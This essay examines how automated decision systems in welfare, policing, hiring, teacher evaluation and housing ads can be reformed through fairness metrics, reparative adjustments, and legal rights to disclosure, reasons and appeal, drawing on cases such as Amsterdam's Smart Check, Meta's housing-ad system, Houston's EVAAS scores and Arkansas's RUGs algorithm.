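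In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists and whether you qualify. *Compliance costs* include filling in forms, collecting documents and attending interviews. *Psychological costs* include stress, stigma and the loss of control from having to satisfy an official. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often choose these burdens, and can use them to make policy without saying so. For example, a welfare office can reduce the number of claimants by asking for another document, without changing who is eligible.

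Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, measured the effect of reducing the first two costs. They ran a randomised trial with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for the federal food assistance programme once called food stamps but were not enrolled. One group got nothing new. Another was told that they probably qualified. A third got the same information and an offer of help with the application. Over the next nine months, 6 percent of the first group enrolled, compared with 11 percent of the second and 18 percent of the third.

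For every 10,000 people, information and help together brought in about 1,200 who would otherwise have gone without food assistance. The eligibility rules, the size of the benefit and who decided the applications did not change. Because everyone who qualifies can get food assistance, these people did not take anyone else's place, as they might have in the queue for border appointments.

We can learn only so much about software from the trial, because it did not test an automated decision system and the help came from people, who could deal with problems that no redesigned web page would have solved. Most of the people offered help still did not enrol. Those who enrolled because of the information or the help had higher incomes and were less sick, on average, than those who enrolled without either. This gives some support to economists who defend paperwork as a way of discouraging people who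 need a benefit less. But that defence doesn't seem very good when the people discouraged by the paperwork are older, poor and probably entitled to the money.

Making an application easier can also give the operator more power. The welfare office could spare applicants most of the form by filling it in from tax, bank and housing records. But the office would then hold all those records, and could use them to look for discrepancies long after approving the application. HMRC's use of travel records to stop Child Benefit payments shows how much harm such checks can do.

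### Two separate judgements

Rewritten letters, a repaired camera and help with a form all leave the operator with the same options, so none of them is a non-reformist reform by the test of power. But using that test alone would not distinguish a politer letter, which might bring applicants no money, from the help offered in Pennsylvania, which got food assistance to many people.

Judging power and material gain separately makes more sense, much as Stahly-Butts and Akbar list them as separate elements. To judge gains, it helps to know how many people get something they would otherwise have missed, how much it is worth to them, and whether anyone else loses it. Less confusion and fear would count as a gain, though usually a smaller one than a month's rent.

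Claimants can reasonably campaign for an easier form while admitting that it will leave the managers in charge. Sometimes they can ask for a little more. If the welfare office repairs its upload page, it could still let the page break again next year. A binding regulation could pause deadlines while the page is down and let anyone submit a paper form instead. The page would look the same to applicants, but managers could no longer refuse someone a benefit because the office's website had failed.

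## Making errors more equal between groups

Unlike a repair to the upload page, a statistical fairness fix changes the welfare office's scores, or the cut-off above which the office investigates, so that mistakes fall more evenly on different groups. It can change which applicants lose their payments next week, so its effect is more direct than that of a politer letter. But the managers usually choose the fix, the groups it covers and the measure of fairness, and they can later change any of these.

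### Error rates, calibration and parity

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. These come up most often:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the software flags anyway. If the office has 1,000 honest applicants (shorthand here for anyone whose form is correct) and investigates 90 of them, the rate is 9%. When two groups have equal rates, an honest person runs the same risk in either.
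- *Calibration* means that a score has the same meaning for everyone. If 30% of the people in group A with a score of 0.3 have misreported, so have 30% of the people in group B with that score. Where the software only gives a flag, the equivalent is that flags are right equally often in each group.
- *Demographic parity* means that the office flags the same share of each group, however many people in it have misreported.

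A little algebra shows why these can conflict. Let p be the share of a group that misreports, t the share of misreporters the software catches, and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is then

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the software catches 29% of misreporters and flags 9% of honest people in both groups, but 5% of one group misreport and 10% of the other. Of the people flagged, 14.5% in the first group and 26.4% in the second will be misreporters. The office will also flag 10% of the first group and 11% of the second, so it fails demographic parity too. The vendor could make flags equally accurate in both groups, while still catching 29% of misreporters, by flagging 19% of honest people in the second group, more than twice the rate in the first. The conflict goes away if both groups misreport at the same rate, or if the software makes no mistakes.

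The dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, was about this conflict. ProPublica objected to the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both could be right because police had rearrested a larger share of the Black defendants in the data. In 2017, papers by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova proved that no tool could satisfy both sides. These proofs take p as given, but an arrest record depends partly on whom the police watch, so p may be biased.

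According to Narayanan, the academic argument over which measure was right made little difference to public opinion, because people thought the meaning of the disparity was obvious. He thinks unequal error rates matter as a warning that the wider system may be discriminating, and he would never treat a fairness measure as a constraint for software to satisfy.

### The same 855 mistakes

Suppose the welfare office's 10,000 applicants belong to two groups. Group A has 6,000 people, of whom 300 misreport, and group B has 4,000, of whom 200 misreport. The misreporting rate is 5% in both groups, so the measures need not conflict. The model is poor, and only 145 of the office's 1,000 investigations find a misreport. The other 855 investigations are of honest people, and honest applicants in group B are three times as likely to be investigated as those in group A.

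The vendor then adjusts the model until both groups have a false positive rate of 9%. Alternatively, the city council could leave the model alone and limit the office to 500 investigations a year. If the same share of investigations found a misreport, the results would be:

| | Honest people investigated in A | Honest people investigated in B | Total | All investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 285 (5%) | 570 (15%) | 855 | 1,000 |
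| Equal error rates | 513 (9%) | 342 (9%) | 855 | 1,000 |
| Cap, original model | about 143 (2.5%) | 285 (7.5%) | about 428 | 500 |

Equalising the rates moves 228 wrongful investigations from group B to group A. This has some value, particularly if officials have treated people in group B as suspects for years. But the same number of honest people still have their payments suspended, and the managers still set the number of investigations.

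In both groups, even group B, fewer honest people would face an investigation with the biased model and a cap than with equal error rates and no cap. Yet anyone who checked only whether the false positive rates were equal would call the capped system the unfair one. The council could also combine the cap with equal error rates, which would lower the false positive rate to 4.5% in each group.

Under the cap, the office would find only about 73 misreports instead of 145. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because the office would drop the applications with the lowest scores first, but some councils would still think it too high. The cap would reduce the managers' power because they could no longer decide how many people to investigate. This depends on someone else setting the cap, since managers who set it themselves could raise it the following year.

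### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to equalise errors in Smart Check, its model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model. The city had given the reporters its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

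The project began in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review article, reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets people see how it reached a score. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

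Amsterdam's model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could also reproduce the investigators' prejudices. The training cases were unrepresentative, too. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the original model, comparing Dutch citizens with everyone else:

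| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

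That is a humane reason, but the choice also made the problem look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, they were about 70% more likely. The city's figure is lower because it divided wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. Nothing suggests that officials picked the measure to make the model look better, but nobody outside the city government had to agree to it.

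In 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is rare. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

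To correct the model, the city used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

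However, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups the city had not compared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could not guarantee fair treatment for subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. There will always be another subgroup to check, and bias is harder to detect in smaller subgroups.

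### What the claimants' council wanted

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. After officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council persuaded them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it told the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and affected their fundamental rights.

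The city went ahead. De Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group". That may be true, but people who live on benefits have good reason to feel strongly about investigations, and the council's main argument was about proportion. In Gorz's terms, the council had a subordinate power, because it could improve the model but not prevent its use. The elected city council hardly did better, since officials told its members about the project only in the month they had planned to begin the pilot.

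In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

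Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance, because there were so few applications once they were split by group and then by result. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because the accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced screening by caseworkers, while the MIT Technology Review article says a person reviewed each application at the same time.

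Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says it is only really possible to establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's earlier tests had looked good, and the new bias showed up only with real applicants.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

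Reweighting took no decision away from the city. Officials had chosen the goal, the data, the cut-off and the measure of fairness, and they could also decide whether to carry on. The tests gave critics influence, though not a veto, because the city had measured the bias and disclosed so much that its politicians could expect embarrassment if they continued. This helped critics more than the reweighting did. Campaigners might sensibly demand that an office publish its error rates even if they expect nothing from attempts to equalise them.

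Bias also continued after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought the city had avoided dealing with that problem. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always pointed this out. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demand for documents, and officials' distrust of claimants. An unbiased model would have done nothing about living costs or the demand for documents, and might well have made the distrust worse.

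### Meta's housing ads, with a court behind them

Amsterdam chose its own fairness measure and could drop it at any time. Meta, by contrast, had to satisfy the Justice Department and a federal court when it built the Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

Meta decides which ad to show a user by holding an instant auction. An ad's value in the auction is

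bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. If a housing ad is reaching too few women, the system can raise the bid for users when showing them the ad would probably help correct the imbalance, or lower it for others, and advertisers never see the adjustment.

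Imana and colleagues tested whether this works by running the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta doesn't allow unlabelled housing ads, so they advertised other things, including golf, a hair product and university courses. They ran 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex, using audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

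With the system, the racial mix of the audience was within 10% of the estimated target in all 18 comparisons and within 5% in 15 of them. It was more than 10% off every time without the system. The mix by sex needed much less correction, because 15 of the 18 ads were already within 5%.

The target is the weak point because outsiders can't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women ended up with similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

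The system made delivery fairer, but ads with it on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. This is called *levelling down*, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. The losses were avoidable. When the researchers divided an ad's budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money.

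Meta could meet its targets mostly with small ads, leaving a large share of impressions to ads that miss them. The target for race let 19% of ads miss it, and in a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of impressions. They do not show that Meta took advantage of this.

### Did enforcement make a difference?

Meta also uses the system voluntarily for job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 60–65% with the system off. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, much closer to the result with the system off, and the variance stayed above the 10% allowed for housing.

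This result comes from one ad, repeated on three audiences, so it can't prove that Meta tries less hard where nobody can force it to. But a sceptic would expect this result, because Meta used the same framework in all three areas and had published binding targets for only one.

Enforcement therefore partly changes the verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) let either side start a dispute procedure that might end in court if Meta missed its targets for two reporting periods in a row. That is a real limit on an operator. The $115,054 civil penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, although the Department describes it as the most the law allowed.

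The people looking for homes gained no such power. If a tenants' organisation had been able to take Meta back to court, the settlement would have come much closer to a non-reformist reform.

The obligation lapsed on June 27, 2026, the end date in a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court, unless the parties agreed to extend it. Meta may well still run the system, but it would now do so for housing ads without that obligation, much as with job and credit ads. The government had also promised not to sue over the same allegations during the term. It can bring a new case if it thinks Meta is breaking the Fair Housing Act, so Meta still has some reason to be careful.

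### The algorithm and the office around it

Narayanan counts Meta's system among the few cases of algorithmic discrimination that ended somewhat happily, and points out that none would have done so without public scrutiny or legal pressure. More often, he thinks, asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making process. The algorithm is one part of that process, along with the goals, the policy, the officials and the people they deal with.

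In the welfare office example, the adjusted model investigates 9% of honest applicants in each group. Suppose group A's cases go to a well-staffed branch that clears people in two weeks, while group B's go to a branch that takes eight. The 513 honest applicants investigated in group A lose a total of 1,026 weeks of payments, and the 342 in group B lose 2,736. An average honest applicant in group B therefore loses four times as much as one in group A, even though the error rates are identical. Hiring more investigators at the slow branch would help more than any change to the model.

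Narayanan argues that officials often discover what they value only when they have to choose between particular policies, rather than stating their goals first and leaving software to find the best policy and front-line staff to carry it out. An algorithm needs a goal in advance. If officials can't supply one, engineers may pick whatever is easiest to predict, though nobody authorized them to make that choice. Front-line staff also notice things that rule-makers didn't foresee, such as a young defendant's lesser culpability, so an office that removes their discretion can become crueller without becoming less accurate.

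He therefore wants researchers to compare changes to the office with changes to the model. Some of the money for a better model might do more good if the office spent it on helping more people, even if the office then became slightly worse at finding those in greatest need. He makes a similar complaint about hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, which some places now require by law, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will be good at the job. If a product can't do this, it rejects people of every race for no good reason, even if its error rates are equal.

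This is a better account of fairness than any single measure, and it brings more of the managers' choices into view, but it doesn't settle who should make them. In 2016, journalists found that a white resident's chance of living in an area with free same-day delivery from Amazon was more than double a Black resident's. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan says that how much of a gap is acceptable, and who gets to decide, are questions for democratic politics, not scholarship. But claimants are a small minority, and he acknowledges that redistribution is unpopular with the American public. A majority could debate the welfare office's goals openly, choose harsh ones, and leave applicants with as little power as before.

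He also has a more practical worry, which is that campaigners have found it much harder to win procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, than to get operators to correct a statistical gap. One reason is that these protections need staff, and operators often buy software to save on staff. Equal error rates are a popular remedy partly because the vendor can usually deliver them without anyone hiring more people.

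### Repair instead of parity

In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang also reject the usual statistical fixes, but on the grounds that methods aimed at parity can't deal with inequalities built into society. They want algorithms to help undo past harm, with particular attention to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. They also want designers to abandon some systems. Where a system stays in use, though, reparation can be a statistical adjustment that deliberately favours people who have lost out.

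Suppose the welfare office accepts that it has treated group B unfairly for years. It lowers group B's false positive rate to 5% instead of aiming for 9% in both groups, so 190 people in group B are wrongly investigated. If the total stays at 855, the other 665 are in group A, whose rate rises to almost 12%.

Group B gains a good deal, and the office has at least admitted that the past matters. But the office caused the harm, and its repair makes claimants in group A worse off. It would be fairer to lower group B's rate to 5% and leave group A's where it was. If the office still found the same 145 misreports, it would carry out 620 investigations instead of 1,000. The repair would then disrupt the managers' plans rather than harm other poor people.

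Using different cut-offs also faces legal and political obstacles. Many countries restrict the use of race or sex in decisions about individuals, so an office might need a new law first. Narayanan cites a warning from Solon Barocas, another fairness researcher, that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Davis, Williams and Yang state their aims openly, so people can debate them honestly, though this doesn't make the debate easier to win.

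A more basic problem is that the adjustment helps only future applicants. The 570 honest people in group B whom the office investigated last year get nothing from it unless they apply again. Stahly-Butts and Akbar include repair among the elements of a radical reform, by which they mean things like compensation and retroactive changes in the law.

Compensation seems to be rare. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 reported incidents involving AI and found some form of remedy in only 15% of them, while 6% mentioned compensation. About half of the incidents led to a statement from whoever was responsible. They used a language model to classify the reports, which were mostly public, so they will have missed some private settlements.

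A reparative adjustment fares the same as an ordinary one on the test of power. If the managers decide which groups deserve repair and how much, they can cancel it after the next election. By contrast, a law could entitle every wrongly investigated applicant to £200 and let her sue for it. The 855 wrongful investigations would then cost the office £171,000 a year however it divided them between the groups, so the managers could save money only by making fewer mistakes.

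## Rights to disclosure, reasons and appeal

A law that promised £200 to every wrongly investigated applicant would be worth little if the welfare office alone decided which investigations were wrong. Applicants would have an enforceable right only if someone outside the office, such as a tribunal, could order the managers to pay. Reasons and appeals also need outside enforcement, because otherwise the office can choose whether to provide them.

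Any right of this kind limits the operator, but how much depends on the remedy. An individual remedy reverses one decision. Suppose the office wrongly suspends 855 people's payments, 90 of them appeal, and 60 win. Those 60 get their money back, but the office can suspend another 855 people next year. If the office keeps losing appeals, its managers might decide to change the rule, but they wouldn't have to. A systemic remedy strikes down the rule or bars the office from using the software, so it also protects people who would never have appealed.

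### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, software from SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

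The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. According to the 2017 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, SAS kept its algorithm secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change all the other teachers' scores.

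The judge rejected the teachers' claims that the scores were irrational, that the standard was too vague, and that the district had denied them equal protection. In his view, the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The only claim he let go forward was that the district threatened to take away people's jobs without giving them a fair chance to show that a score was wrong. He wrote that the remedy for such secrecy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Teachers therefore had no right to see the code, but the district could not use its secrecy to defend sacking them.

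The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using unverifiable scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national union, the district also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to make recommendations on teacher appraisal.

The Houston school district had already dropped the algorithm when it settled the lawsuit, which is often counted as a victory over the algorithm. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the contract with the vendor ended in 2016. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision. The settlement clearly stopped the district from going back to the old practice, which mattered because its lawyers had told the court that it was still looking at similar products,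 including EVAAS.

Test scores later returned to Houston's teacher evaluations in another form. Texas replaced the city's elected school board with appointed managers in 2023, and the new superintendent announced an evaluation system that would eventually affect jobs and pay. The union sued again, and the managers switched to a state-approved system about a week later, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state-approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023). In 2025 the managers unanimously approved another system. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reports that students' progress on tests makes up 35% of a teacher's score and classroom observations 45%, and that the district planned to link evaluation scores to many employees' pay from 2026–27. The district dropped a proposed student survey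 after most campus committees objected.

The settlement prevents dismissals based on a score that teachers cannot check, but it does not restrict the use of verifiable scores or give teachers a say over how much test results should count.

### Care hours in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help disabled people on a Medicaid programme needed at home. (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes.) In January 2016 the department switched to an algorithm called RUGs. A nurse asked 286 questions, and the software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

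By May the switch had cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had to stay in soiled clothing.

Her case and those of the other claimants led to different remedies at different stages. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that a hearing officer reversed the cut to Bradley Ledgerwood's hours. That decision left the algorithm in place for everyone else. In November 2016 a federal court ordered the department to explain cuts in plain terms, but the department could still make the cuts.

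Ledgerwood, Jones and five others then challenged the rule itself. State law required public notice of a new rule, but the department had not mentioned the algorithm in its notice. Beneficiaries had even received a letter saying they would "continue to receive the same services". Chief Justice Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order protecting the seven because they would probably win on the question of notice. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using RUGs to set anyone's hours until it adopted the rule properly.

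That remedy is systemic, but the reason for it was procedural, so the department could in principle have brought the algorithm back by announcing it correctly, but it tried a quicker way. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that a week later Griffen had to repeat his order and called in the department's lawyers to explain why they were not in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later threw out his contempt finding. Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the order by getting legislators to approve an emergency rule.

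In January 2019 the department replaced RUGs with another assessment that also used an algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the lawyers who had fought RUGs, reports that the new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as entirely ineligible. Some lost their care while their appeals were pending, although Medicaid rules already prohibited this. Three of them went without services for two to three months, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022), the federal appeals court ruling that let their lawsuit continue. The department called this a mistake. The plaintiffs said it had happened to at least 30 people, who got their care back only when a lawyer intervened.

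The case ended in 2023 with a $460,000 settlement, including $120,000 for each plaintiff. The more important term was that care would continue automatically for anyone who appealed on time, unless they opted out (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). Before, people had to know to ask for this.

This is the closest the Arkansas claimants came to winning a non-reformist reform. The department can no longer cut someone's care before hearing their appeal, and it cannot drop the rule on its own without breaking the settlement. Applicants at the invented welfare office would gain a great deal from the same protection. But the Arkansas department still chooses the algorithm and sets the hours, and anyone who misses the appeal deadline, now 35 days, loses the protection.

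### What European law gives people

In the European Union, people can challenge automated decisions without relying on constitutional principles or defective notices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, people can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

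The word "solely" gave operators an obvious way to avoid the rule by having somebody else take the last step. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application was then refused. When she asked how it had worked out the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

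Amsterdam said its Smart Check pilot involved no automated decisions because employees checked every flag. After the SCHUFA ruling, a city making that argument would also have to consider how heavily its employees relied on the flags.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to understand which of her data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. The company also could not refuse to explain just by invoking trade secrets. It had to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's. This goes further than the Houston ruling, where the judge would have let SAS keep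 its trade secrets.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an operator uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to have the decision changed.

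People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and public benefits to 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amended wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so an operator could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court settles the question, the GDPR, which the amended Act leaves in force, is the safer basis for a claim.

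Most of these European rights are individual. A systemic remedy is still possible, because data protection authorities can order an operator to stop processing people's data, and people can complain to them without paying for a lawyer. But the authority decides whether to act on the wider problem.

### Can a reviewer correct the machine?

Both Article 22 and many American policies depend heavily on human review. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They often fail to recognise a bad recommendation, and their corrections can introduce new errors. Green's more serious charge is that requiring human review makes flawed software acceptable. Officials can buy a tool they would struggle to defend on its own, promise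 that a human will have the final say, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

Newer experiments mostly support the claim about people's abilities. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. These were online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill, but experience may not help much. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy followed discriminatory advice on hiring and lending as readily as fair advice.

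A technical fault caused the software at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff could see other information about the family and had the authority to disagree with the recommendation.

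That authority is easy to lose. Houston's school district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard a teacher's EVAAS score. The judge did not believe this because the district, in its own targets, used the score to decide which teachers were ineffective. In Arkansas, nurses still visited people at home under RUGs, but they could no longer act on what they saw there.

Green's argument about legitimacy is harder to test, for the same reasons that other claims about entrenchment are, but the remedy Green proposes is sensible even without that argument. An agency would have to justify using the software at all, and show evidence that its reviewers can do the job, before a public body approved it. The managers of the welfare office would then lose the choice of whether to run the system, which ordinary human review leaves to them.

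### New York's audit law

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very low one, though it can still be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

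For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or largely outweigh it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law.

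The city also had trouble detecting non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The auditors also called the city's helpline to test how it handled such complaints, and three-quarters of their calls were sent to the wrong place.

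The law formally barred employers from using an untested tool without telling anyone and let a city department fine them, but the department barely used that power. The law gave candidates no right to an explanation or an appeal, so they could not step in when the department did nothing.

### Which explanations help people challenge a system?

In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling a person how different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. A welfare office might write, "We would not have investigated you if you had been registered at one address instead of three." This explanation is short, needs no mathematics, and gives the applicant something to act on.

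In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that telling people how to get a better result from an algorithm gives them more power to reach their own goals, but also gives the state power over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency whose software tells parents what to change if they want to keep their child. They might have to move house or get treatment without understanding why it would help, and they could hardly refuse.

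Pamuk's other example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under it, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. About 1,400 students lost their visas in the first month and a half, without seeing any evidence. If the government had told them which phrases the software looked for, other students would have known what to avoid posting, and the policy would have controlled their speech more effectively.

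Most people cannot interpret the published details of a model, so they need experts, who often work for the companies that build such tools. Pamuk accepts that publishing them is better than secrecy, but thinks it replaces some dependence on officials with dependence on specialists.

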